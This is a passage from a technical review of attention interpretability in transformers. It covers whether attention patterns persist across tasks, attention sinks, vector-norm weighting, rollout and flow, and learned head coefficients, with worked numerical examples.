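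*Pay Attention to MLPs* (2021) avoids the handicap by pretraining a model, gMLP, that never had attention. gMLP mixes information between positions with trained weights that are the same for every input. A second version, aMLP, adds one small attention head to each block, compared with BERT's twelve. The table compares the three models at a similar size. SST-2 is a version of the SST sentiment task, and SQuAD is a question-answering dataset whose second version includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. The SQuAD scores are F1 percentages, and the others are accuracies.

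| Model | SST-2 | MultiNLI | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8 | 85.6 | 90.2 | 78.6 |
| gMLP, no attention | 94.2 | 83.7 | 86.7 | 70.1 |
| aMLP, one small head | 93.4 | 85.9 | 90.7 | 80.9 |

Without attention, gMLP does slightly better than BERT on sentiment and worse on all three two-text tests. Adding a small attention head closes the gap, and on MultiNLI examples the head mainly aligns words between the two sentences. This is better evidence that task types differ than the 2019 collapse on SNLI, because gMLP always has access to both texts.

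Attention lets a smaller model align two texts, but a large enough model can do so without attention. A gMLP with 941 million parameters scored 82.1 on SQuAD 2.0, above the 81.0 of a BERT about a third its size.

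## Whether a transformer's attention patterns stay the same from task to task

The recurrent classifiers of 2019 learned their attention from scratch for each task. A transformer such as BERT learns its attention heads in pretraining and then uses the same heads for sentiment, inference and question answering. Whether the heads behave alike across these tasks depends on whether we compare the shape of each head's attention maps, the set of heads that matter to the output, or the words that receive attention. For example, a head that always attends to the previous word produces maps of the same shape on every task, but the words it highlights differ from text to text.

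In the 67 language models that Maiorca and colleagues compared, the words that received attention depended almost entirely on the document, but a profile of each model's attention heads hardly changed between two halves of the document collection (correlation 0.99).

### Five shapes of attention map

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, examined a version of BERT with 12 layers of 12 heads. They fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training on one task at a time, on seven datasets from a benchmark called GLUE. SST-2 tests sentiment, MRPC and QQP (the Quora question pairs) test paraphrase, STS-B tests similarity of meaning, and MultiNLI and RTE test inference. In QNLI the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Looking through the attention maps, they found five types:

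- **Vertical:** all positions attend to the same few positions, mainly the special markers that open the input and separate its sentences.
- **Diagonal:** each position attends to the previous or next word.
- **Vertical and diagonal:** a mixture of the two.
- **Block:** in a pair of sentences, the words of each sentence attend to one another.
- **Heterogeneous:** anything else, with a layout that varies with the input.

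Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 attention maps by hand and trained a small image classifier on them, which reached an F1 of 0.86. They then used it to sort the maps from up to 1,000 validation examples per dataset. The same types of map recurred across heads and tasks. Heterogeneous maps made up between 32 per cent (MRPC) and 61 per cent (QQP) of the total, which the researchers treat as an upper limit on the share of heads that could capture something linguistic. The remaining 39 to 68 per cent follow word order, sentence boundaries and markers, regardless of what the words mean.

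The two extremes, QQP and MRPC, are both paraphrase datasets, so the kind of task can hardly explain the difference. QQP has about 400,000 examples and MRPC fewer than 6,000, so the QQP model had far more training steps to change its attention.

The types are also very broad. Two vertical maps can highlight different positions, and two heterogeneous maps may have nothing in common. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) therefore report a fairly weak kind of stability in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. They ran a similar classifier on BERT before and after fine-tuning, and the mix of types hardly changed.

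### Fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers

Kovaleva and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity between each head's attention map in the pretrained model and its map in the fine-tuned model for every validation example. On every dataset except QQP, the last two layers changed most. The amount of training can't fully explain this exception, since MultiNLI is slightly larger than QQP and its model followed the usual pattern.

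Cosine similarity can hide changes that a reader of heatmaps would care about. Suppose a word gives 0.8 of its attention to a separator and 0.2 to "waste", and after fine-tuning it gives the 0.2 to "plot" instead. The cosine between the two sets of weights is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

so the head looks almost unchanged, although all of its attention to ordinary words has moved.

Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that the last two layers encode task-specific features, and credit those features with the gain in performance from fine-tuning, which averaged 35.9 points. But the scores before fine-tuning were close to chance on several datasets (49.1 per cent on SST-2, 31.7 on MultiNLI), so almost any successful training would have produced a large gain. The comparison doesn't show that new attention patterns caused it.

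Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) compared tasks more directly in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*. They fine-tuned BERT and XLNet, a transformer with a different pretraining objective, on MultiNLI, QNLI, QQP and SST-2. They ran the models on the same newspaper sentences, so any difference in attention had to come from the training. For each head in a layer, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to find the most similar head in a layer of another model, then averaged the similarity scores over the layer.

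The bottom layers stayed similar across tasks, while the top layers diverged. Because the measure uses the best match, a pattern that had only moved to another head in the same layer would count as unchanged, so reshuffling alone is unlikely to explain the divergence at the top. Wu and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that back-propagation, the standard training procedure, would naturally change the top layers more. In their last experiment, they froze the bottom layers and fine-tuned only the rest, and the models performed about as well as with full fine-tuning, which suggests that the bottom layers don't need to change.

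### Which heads a fine-tuned BERT needs

To find out which heads matter, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled one head at a time by making its attention uniform, then measured the model's score. On every dataset, disabling some heads lowered the score and disabling others raised it. The largest gain from disabling a single head was 0.1 points on STS-B and 1.2 points on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, disabling a random head raised the score on average. Disabling all twelve heads in the first layer raised the RTE score by 3.2 points, while disabling a whole layer lowered scores on QNLI and MultiNLI by up to 0.2 points.

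The gains are probably overstated, because Kovaleva and colleagues picked the best of 144 heads or 12 layers on the same examples they used to measure the gain. RTE's validation set has only 277 examples, so a gain of 3.2 points is about nine more correct answers. The small losses are more informative, because they mean that BERT can do without the learned attention of most individual heads.

Kovaleva and colleagues searched the pretrained model for heads that link a word to its semantic roles, such as "agitated" to the person who is agitated. In 473 annotated sentences, two of the 144 heads did this noticeably more than the rest, but disabling either one did not lower accuracy on any of the seven datasets. By contrast, the STS-B and RTE models both relied on the same pair of heads, which gave large weights to words that appear in both sentences in a random sample of maps. Matching words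 is a sensible strategy for both tasks, and the pattern, the heads and their importance all carried over from one to the other. Kovaleva and colleagues found no comparable interpretation for the heads that mattered on other datasets.

Prasanna and colleagues removed many heads at once. They fine-tuned BERT on nine GLUE datasets, with five random starting points each, and scored every head by

I_h = E |∂L/∂ξ_h|

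where L is the model's loss, ξ_h is a switch that multiplies the head's output, and E is the average over examples. This is a gradient score for heads instead of words. They scored the MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, in the same way. They then repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring components for as long as the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original performance.

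Some heads survived on every dataset, and MRPC and QNLI shared over half of their surviving heads. Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, because the surviving networks mostly contained more than half of the model, and two random selections of half the heads would share about half of their members. Prasanna and colleagues describe the overlaps as larger than chance but not particularly large. Similar tasks did not share more heads than dissimilar ones. The two paraphrase datasets had less in common than MRPC and MultiNLI.

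The surviving heads also changed considerably when only the random starting point was different (agreement between runs had a kappa of 0.15 to 0.32), so a difference between two tasks may not reflect the tasks at all. Prasanna and colleagues attribute this instability to the fact that most heads score low, and removing one of them does about as little harm as removing another.

They then fine-tuned three kinds of reduced network again from the pretrained weights: one with the surviving components, one with a random selection of the same size, and one built mainly from the components they had removed. On MultiNLI, where the full model scores 0.84, these networks scored 0.80, 0.79 and 0.80 respectively. On QNLI, where the full model scores 0.92, they scored 0.89, 0.84 and 0.77, so the choice of components mattered more. For some tasks, then, BERT can learn to use almost any large set of its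 pretrained heads.

The shape of a head's attention maps didn't predict its survival either. Across the 144 heads, the correlation between having heterogeneous maps and surviving from all starting points was 0.015. Multiplying the attention weights by the size of the vectors they apply to raised it only to 0.025.

### Recognising a task and learning it from examples

When the prompt specifies the task, a large language model uses the same parameters for every task, so its attention maps differ only because the text does. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, studied six such models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, on seven classification datasets. Each prompt contained eight labeled examples, followed by a text for the model to label.

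They separated two things that the model has to get right. Task recognition means knowing which labels are possible, such as "positive" and "negative". Task learning means choosing the correct one. A language model scores each token in its vocabulary by the dot product of its final vector with that token's output vector, so a head can be judged by the direction in which it pushes the final vector. Let a be the head's output at the last position, u_y the output vector for label y, and P the projection onto the space spanned by the label vectors. The two scores are

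recognition = ‖P a‖

learning = average over wrong labels y′ of a·(u_correct − u_y′), divided by ‖P a‖

Yang and colleagues selected the top 3 per cent of heads on each score. Removing the recognition heads from Llama3-8B cut the share of answers that were possible labels from nearly 100 per cent to about 20 per cent. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 per cent, though most answers were still possible labels.

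Across the 21 dataset pairs, recognition heads overlapped much more than learning heads. Some of this overlap follows from how the score is defined. SST-2 and MR, another film-review dataset, have the same two labels, and the three inference datasets all use "true" and "false", so in these pairs the score measures some or all of the same directions. But the heads also transferred between datasets with different labels. In three Llama models, removing the recognition heads found on SST-2 brought accuracy on two inference datasets, RTE and CB, close to zero. The effect was smaller on SNLI and on a dataset for classifying questions by type, and it was generally smaller in the two Qwen models.

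Another experiment combined two tasks in one prompt. After examples such as "France, big → Paris, small", the model had to name a capital and then an antonym. The table compares the heads found for the two tasks using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random sets of this size would score about 0.015.

| Heads | Jaccard index, top 3% | Spearman correlation, all heads |
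|---|---|---|
| Task recognition | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Task learning | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Capitals and antonyms share no labels, so the earlier worry about shared labels doesn't apply. The shared prompt format may still have raised the values in both rows. Removing one task's recognition heads hurt performance on the other task, while removing its learning heads had little effect on the other task.

Recognition heads give more weight to the labels in the examples, while learning heads give more weight to the text the model has to classify. A recognition head can therefore keep the same role when the task changes from film reviews to inference, even though the highlighted words change from "positive" to "true".

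### Different prompts for one task

If particular tasks relied on particular heads, rewording a prompt shouldn't change which heads matter. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this for each head on 50 datasets of simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They specified each task with either examples or a short instruction.

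1. Record the head's average output over prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Insert this average into a prompt that doesn't reveal the task, for instance because its examples have shuffled labels.
3. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

Of the 20 highest-scoring heads when tasks were posed through examples and the 20 when they were posed through instructions, 7 were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. The larger model has 1,024 heads, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.4. So the two ways of posing a task share some heads but mostly depend on different ones. Davidson and colleagues note that their method could have missed a common representation.

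Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found that many of the same attention heads represent a task whether the prompt gives instructions or examples. They translated each head's output into the vocabulary tokens it promotes most and looked for heads whose output describes the task. For the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", one such head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "cities". On average, 73 per cent of these heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. The criterion is lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten tokens fits the task in at least 10 per cent of the prompts. But a further test supports the result. Inserting the heads' average outputs into a prompt with no information about the task raised accuracy by similar amounts, whether the outputs came from instructions or examples.

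The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they select different heads. Davidson and colleagues choose heads by their effect on the answer, while the 2026 study chooses them by what their output means.

### How much the choice of method matters

The overlap in important heads between tasks also depends on how researchers define importance. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the heads and MLP blocks responsible for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. They selected the top 10 per cent of components for each example and kept those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples. With one gradient-based method, these recurring components made up a median of 88.6 per cent of an example's selection. Yet removing another task's components hurt accuracy almost as much as removing the task's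 own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points.

Two tasks analysed with this method had a Jaccard index of 0.56, but when Li and Subramani analysed one task with two different methods, the index was only 0.23. Changing the method thus altered the selection more than changing the task did. Their result is weaker evidence about attention than about the model as a whole, because MLP blocks dominated many of the selections and made up more than 90 per cent of them in the two Gemma models.

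Tasks appear to share few heads under other definitions. *CASS* (2026), a paper on merging language models, compares the most task-selective fifth of heads for each task and reports little overlap for most pairs of tasks, and moderate overlap between coding and mathematics. But its selectivity score compares a head's contribution to one task with that head's average contribution across all tasks. A head that is equally important to every task scores zero, so the definition excludes the heads most likely to be shared.

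*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) ranks attention heads by the effect of removing them while a model reproduces memorised text. The top fifth overlapped strongly between examples from the same domain but less between examples from different domains, especially in larger models. Even so, about 1.4 per cent of the heads in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 mattered in every domain.

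### A constant pattern and a single prediction

Suppose a head has the same attention weights α_t on two texts of equal length, one of which the model classifies as positive and the other as negative. The head's output is Σ_t α_t v_t, where v_t is the value vector at position t. The difference between its outputs on the two texts is

Σ_t α_t (v_t − v′_t)

All of this difference comes from the value vectors. The attention map correctly shows which positions the head combined, but it is the same for both texts, so it cannot explain why the model classified them differently. The model could still depend on the weights, because moving them to other positions might change both outputs.

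gMLP, the model without attention from the previous section, is an extreme case: a heatmap of its fixed mixing weights would be identical for the best and the worst review in the dataset.

A head can have a constant attention pattern and still be indispensable. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a few "universal heads" that matter on many tasks. Removing them often makes a model repeat itself or produce nonsense. One of them, in Llama 3.1 8B, attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text, so its attention map can't explain a particular answer. The head that promotes "cities" for a question about capitals promotes "companies" for a question about manufacturers, but an attention map doesn't show this change because it doesn't show what a head outputs.

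Even a well-understood attention pattern is not a reliable sign that a head matters for a task. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares these heads with those that a gradient-based method identifies as causally important for a task. The overlap between the two sets, measured by the Jaccard index, never exceeded 0.17 in GPT-2 Small, 0.06 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.04 in Llama-2-7B. Yet accuracy fell sharply when Yang, Cho and Inoue removed induction heads in tests using prompts with eight labelled examples. Finding and copying earlier labels is particularly useful in such prompts, so the same pattern may matter much more in some settings than in others.

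Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, measured how much the shapes of attention maps reveal about individual predictions. They trained image models on 72 million attention maps from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. They then collected maps for eleven tasks, with 10,000 inputs each. In most tasks the model filled a gap in a Java file, for example with a variable name, a number or a closing bracket. One control task used random tokens instead of code. They grouped each head's maps from all the tasks into clusters of similar shape.

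In the smallest model, most heads produced only a few clusters. The two larger models had more heads with a wide variety of shapes, especially the 7-billion-parameter one. Some shapes were familiar, such as diagonals and vertical lines, but Katzy and colleagues also found nested squares that they had not seen described before. The squares didn't appear when the input was random tokens, so at least some shapes depend on meaningful text. These results come from 256-token inputs in one programming language, where tasks differ much less than sentiment analysis and translation do.

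Katzy and colleagues trained a classifier for each task to predict whether StarCoder2's answer was right, using only the cluster that each head's attention map belonged to. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. The classifiers were between 55 and 70 per cent accurate, and did best when the task was predicting the end of a line. Each classifier relied on a few heads, which differed from task to task.

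StarCoder2's own predictions often improved when a few of the heads that the classifiers relied on most were switched off. In the best case, on the end-of-line task, the 15-billion-parameter model gained a net 271 correct answers on 2,000 inputs. Switching off several hundred heads made it fail on every input it had previously got right. The shapes of the attention maps therefore help locate heads that affect the output, but even the shapes from all 1,920 heads are a weak guide to whether a single answer is right. The shapes also give no direct information about which words produced an answer, because the clustering is designed to group maps that have the same shape but highlight different positions.

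## How many heads and layers are combined into one score per word

A transformer computes many attention weights for each word. On a text of 128 tokens, the 144 heads of the BERT model in the previous section compute about 2.4 million weights, but a heatmap shows only 128 numbers, one per token.

People often combine attention weights into one score per word by averaging. They take the row of weights for the position that the prediction comes from (the marker at the start of the text in BERT, the latest token in a language model) and average it over the heads, and sometimes over the layers as well. This assumes that every weight shows the model used the word, that a given amount of weight always has the same effect, that each position still represents its own word, and that all heads are equally important. None of these assumptions holds reliably, and researchers have proposed a correction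 for each.

### Attention that goes to markers and first tokens

For *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each of the two paragraphs in a passage. Uniform attention would give the two separators in a 128-token passage a combined 1/64. Earlier heads attended more to the start marker, and the deepest heads attended more to full stops and commas.

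Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to a separator is a "no-op", an instruction that does nothing. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head must still attend to something when its function doesn't apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs and picks the right verb 87 per cent of the time, but for words that aren't nouns it mostly attends to the separator. Clark and colleagues doubted that separators collect information about a paragraph for other heads to read, because more than 90 per cent of the attention from separators goes to the separators themselves rather than to the words.

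Gradients support this reading. Clark and colleagues took the derivative of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, where the separator starts to attract a lot of attention, the derivatives for that attention are very small, so changing it slightly hardly affects the output.

In language models that read from left to right, the first token usually attracts this surplus, and researchers call it an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. In the Llama 3.1 family, these made up 46 per cent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 per cent in the 70-billion model and 78 per cent in the 405-billion model.

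Barbero and colleagues think that sinks protect a model from mixing its vectors too much. Every attention layer averages vectors, and repeated averaging makes them alike. A head that attends to the sink leaves the other positions nearly unchanged. In small models they trained, sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and became common with longer texts, as this account predicts. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the other positions' vectors changed much more if the start marker was missing. This result is harder to interpret, because removing the marker can break a model. One of their own models, trained with the marker always first, had a loss of 2.69 with it and 7.56 without it.

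The first token's meaning doesn't seem to be why it attracts attention. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced this attention sink to a circuit in two of a model's blocks that depends only on the left-to-right structure of attention. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token jumps at around layer 2, where that token's vector also suddenly becomes very long.

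Researchers still disagree about whether sinks are idle. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the no-op reading with one in which a model stores information at the sink and retrieves it later. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites an analysis that found structured, global information in the sink. In a left-to-right model, a start marker can't hold information about the particular text, because the first position can't attend to later words and so has the same vectors for every text. Sinks at later positions, or the separators in BERT, could in principle hold information about the words.

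A newer design adds a gate to each head's output, so a head can pass on nothing and doesn't need a sink. For other models, the simple remedy is to leave the sink out of the heatmap and rescale the remaining weights, but this can mislead. Suppose one head gives 0.95 to the start marker, 0.04 to "waste" and 0.01 to "plot", and another gives 0.8 to "waste" and 0.2 to "plot". Removing the marker and rescaling makes the two heads look identical, although the first gives the words only a twentieth as much weight.

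### Large weights on short vectors

A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, so a word's contribution depends on the vector as well as the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output at position i as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where f(x_j) is the vector at position j after the head's value matrix and output matrix have transformed it. They replace the weight α_ij with the length of the whole term, α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖. A word with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.05 then scores 0.04, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 1.0 scores 0.10.

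On Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia passages, BERT's separators had large weights but made small contributions. Across all heads, the more weight a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be (Spearman correlation −0.69). The correlation was −0.34 for the start marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for other tokens. This is good evidence for the no-op reading, since a head that attends to a short vector adds little to the model's computation.

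Left-to-right models show the same pattern. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the start marker had the shortest.

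Vector length also varies among ordinary words. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths is on average 22 per cent of the mean. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but rarity was almost unrelated to attention weight (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words like "the" through their shorter vectors, which a heatmap of attention weights doesn't show.

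In translation, the scores can be checked against human word alignments. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German–English transformer and matched each English word to the German word with the highest score. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8 per cent with plain weights and 25.0 per cent with vector lengths included. The second rate is lower than those of Ding and colleagues' gradient-based alignments and of fast_align, a standard alignment program (28.4 per cent). Averaged over all layers, the error rates were 68.5 and 60.4 per cent, so the choice of layer mattered far more than including vector lengths. The good results also depend on reading the attention one step late, when the English word goes back into the decoder as input. At the step that produces the word, the best layer had an error rate of 41.4 per cent even with vector lengths included.

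A vector's effect on the output depends on its direction as well as its length. In the non-mixing classifier of the first section, a word contributes α_t (θ·h_t) to the logit, so a long vector at right angles to θ contributes nothing. Direction also matters when combining heads. If one head adds a vector to a position and another adds its exact opposite, the vectors cancel even though their lengths sum to a large number. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore add the vectors from all the heads in a layer before measuring the length.

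### Positions that no longer stand for one word

Attention in the first layer averages the vectors of individual tokens. In later layers it averages vectors that already mix several tokens, so a weight on position j is no longer a weight on word j. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) offers two ways to trace attention in an upper layer back to the input. The simpler one, attention rollout, has three steps.

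1. Average the attention maps of all heads in each layer, which gives one matrix W per layer.
2. Replace W with A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I, where I is the identity matrix. A transformer adds what attention brings in to the vector already at each position, and I represents that old vector.
3. Multiply the matrices of all the layers, from the top one down to the first.

Take two tokens and two layers, and suppose the model predicts from position 2. In layer 1, position 1 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to tokens 1 and 2, and position 2 gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Step 2 turns these rows into (0.90, 0.10) and (0.45, 0.55). In layer 2, position 2 has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which become 0.20 and 0.80. Multiplying gives

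token 1: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.54

token 2: 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.46

Attention in the top layer gives more weight to position 2, but rollout gives a higher score to token 1, because layer 1 has already copied much of token 1 into position 2.

The other method, attention flow, treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. A route through the layers can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and a word's score is the largest total flow between that word and the output position. The two routes carry 0.20 and 0.45 for token 1, and 0.10 and 0.55 for token 2, so both tokens score 0.65. Flow scores don't have to sum to 1, because the method computes each word's maximum separately.

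Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer. Given the beginning of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", the model predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. They compared the scores with gradients and with "blank-out", which replaces one word at a time with an unknown token and measures the change in the output. For a DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, they also compared the scores with gradients. The table gives mean Spearman correlations for attention read in the final layer or traced from it.

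| | Verb number, blank-out | Verb number, gradients | SST-2, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Rollout and flow do clearly better than plain attention from the final layer. But plain attention from the first layer, where each position still represents its own word, had correlations of 0.69 with blank-out and 0.53 with gradients, almost the same as rollout's. On SST-2, none of the methods agrees much with gradients. The task or the model may explain this, since DistilBERT is pretrained and the verb model is not.

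Rollout assumes an equal split between old and new information, although the real proportions depend on vector lengths, and it leaves out the MLP blocks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words like "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for what happens to a model's internal vectors. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also points out that rollout gives the same map whichever class scores highest. This means it can't show why a review was classified as negative rather than positive.

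In left-to-right models, rollout is also biased towards early tokens. With two tokens again and uniform attention, position 1 can attend only to itself and position 2 splits its attention equally, so position 2's row in A is (0.25, 0.75). Token 2's share is multiplied by 0.75 at each layer, and after 32 layers it is 0.75³², or about 0.0001. Rollout then attributes almost everything to token 1, even though attention was uniform in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias and recommended correcting for the number of positions that each position can attend to.

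*AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model to compare it with its own method, which manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output. On SQuAD, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's method. Attention flow was too computationally demanding to run on large language models.

### Heads that deserve more weight than others

Averaging gives a head that does nothing for a prediction the same vote as one that determines it. Gradients offer one way to tell them apart. *GMAR* (2025), a method for image models, uses gradients to weight the heads before applying rollout. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, apply the idea inside each layer of a language model. If o = Σ_i λ_i v_i is the output of attention at the latest position and l is the logit of the next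 token, then token i scores

ReLU(λ_i v_i·∇_o l)

This has the same form as α_t (θ·h_t), with the gradient in place of the classifier's weights. It accounts for both the length and the direction of each vector, and changes with the output token. ReLU removes the words that counted against the prediction.

Huang and Chan compute the λ_i in this formula by rescaling the raw query–key scores to run from 0 to 1. They don't use the model's own attention weights because softmax weights are often concentrated on very few tokens. For example, a token whose raw score is 5 below the maximum gets about 1/150 of the top token's weight under softmax, but half the top token's weight after rescaling if the raw scores span a range of 10. Rescaling makes the heatmap easier to read, but its numbers no longer measure what each token added to the output.

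Another approach is to learn from experiments how much each head should count. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give every head one coefficient and score a token by

Σ_h θ_h × (average attention from the generated text to the token in head h)

They find the coefficients θ_h as follows.

1. Let the model answer 2,000 training prompts.
2. For each answer, block attention to a random half of the tokens in all heads, and record how probable the original sentences of the answer still are. Repeat this 32 times.
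3. Adjust the coefficients, starting from equal values, until the summed scores of the tokens left in place correlate as well as possible with those probabilities.

This requires about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half as long as a single run.

One example shows why the heads need different coefficients. Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of a football match and listed one player's field goals, which were 27, 21 and 25 yards long. A head in layer 19 attended to exactly those three numbers, while other heads attended to unrelated parts of the report. Averaging over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

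The coefficients work on tasks they were not trained on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained one set on general instructions and others specifically on news summarization and three kinds of question answering. The general set predicted the effects of removing text about as well as the specific ones. The same was true for a reasoning model when they trained the coefficients on exam problems and tested them on reading comprehension and opinion questions. In both settings, the learned scores also did better than averaged attention and gradients.

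This is direct evidence that the relation between attention and a model's dependence on its input can be stable across tasks, once each head has the right coefficient. However, most of the tasks require the model to find and reuse material from a given text, so heads that copy such material would be useful across them. The test also removes tokens by blocking attention to them, which suits a score built from attention. Clark and colleagues had trained a similar combination of BERT's heads in 2019 to recover grammatical structure, so their weights show which heads track syntax, not which ones affect the output.

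### What 67 language models attend to

The 67-model study by Maiorca and colleagues combines several of these corrections. In Kobayashi and colleagues' notation, with t for the position that attends and s for the position that receives attention, a token's score in a text of n tokens is

(1/n) Σ_h Σ_t α^h_ts ‖f^h(x_s)‖

rescaled so that the scores in a document sum to 1. The formula includes vector lengths, so sinks with short vectors lose most of their weight. It doesn't trace attention back through the layers, and heads differ in importance only through the lengths of their vectors.

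The models come from 38 families and have between 0.27 billion and 117 billion parameters. Each was run on the same 850 documents, 50 from each of 17 kinds of text. Because the models split text into tokens differently, Maiorca and colleagues assigned each token's score to its characters. They then subtracted the average effect of position, so that a shared bias toward the start of a text could not produce agreement.

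A model's scores had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the average of the other models' scores on the same document, and 0.02 with their average on a different document. Part of the 0.87 comes from averaging, which cancels out differences specific to individual models. The correlation is 0.76 between two single models and 0.84 between one model and the average of five others. Even so, the agreement is high for models from different laboratories, given that two training runs of the same 410-million-parameter model that differ only in their random starting values correlate at 0.90.

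The match was still 0.87 after removing punctuation and spaces, so punctuation doesn't explain it. Meaning explains only some of it, because models still agreed with the average of the others at 0.61 on random symbols, DNA-like strings and a single repeated sentence. Maiorca and colleagues also tried to predict the shared scores from properties of the words. Grammatical role was the best predictor, but all the properties together, including frequency and predictability, reached a correlation of only 0.52.

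Adding up the scores by head instead of by token gives each head's share of the total. The 0.99 correlation in the previous section compares these shares between two halves of the document collection. It uses only ten numbers per model, because Maiorca and colleagues first grouped the heads into ten bands by depth. For individual heads, the shares for one document correlate at 0.95 with the average for the other documents. Between models of different architectures, the correlation over the ten bands is 0.37.

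A head's share measures how much the head typically adds to the model's vectors, not where it attends. Each row of an attention map sums to 1, so without the vector lengths every head would have exactly the same share. A head that puts most of its attention weight on a sink has a small share.

A stable share can also be the wrong one for a given purpose. Software can save memory by discarding part of what each head has stored about earlier tokens, but it needs a limit for each head. When Maiorca and colleagues set these limits from the shares measured during ordinary reading, the results were consistently worse than those of an existing method that adapts to each document. Limits based on shares from a second pass, in which the model repeated the document, worked much better, although both sets of shares were stable across documents.

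### Why the average resembles a gradient

As an earlier section showed, these token scores correlate (0.635 for Qwen2.5-0.5B) with the size of the input-output Jacobian, the full derivative of a model's outputs. A short derivation shows why the two should be related.

Take a single layer and hold the attention weights fixed, as Jain and Wallace did. Write M_h for the combined value and output matrices of head h, so that f^h(x) = M_h x. The head then adds α^h_ts M_h x_s to position t, and the derivative of this term with respect to x_s is α^h_ts M_h. For one token s, the two scores are proportional to

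attention: Σ_t Σ_h ‖α^h_ts M_h x_s‖

Jacobian: Σ_t ‖Σ_h α^h_ts M_h‖

where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The attention score measures the size of each head's contribution and then adds the sizes, whereas the Jacobian adds the heads first, so they can cancel. In four trained models, the combined size was at most 17 per cent below what it would be if the heads' matrices were at right angles to one another. The order of the tokens, which matters more for a heatmap, hardly changed between the two methods of adding (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98). The attention score also measures how strongly M_h acts on only one vector, x_s, while the Jacobian covers all directions. The two measures are roughly proportional if x_s is a typical direction for the matrix and all the input vectors have similar lengths.

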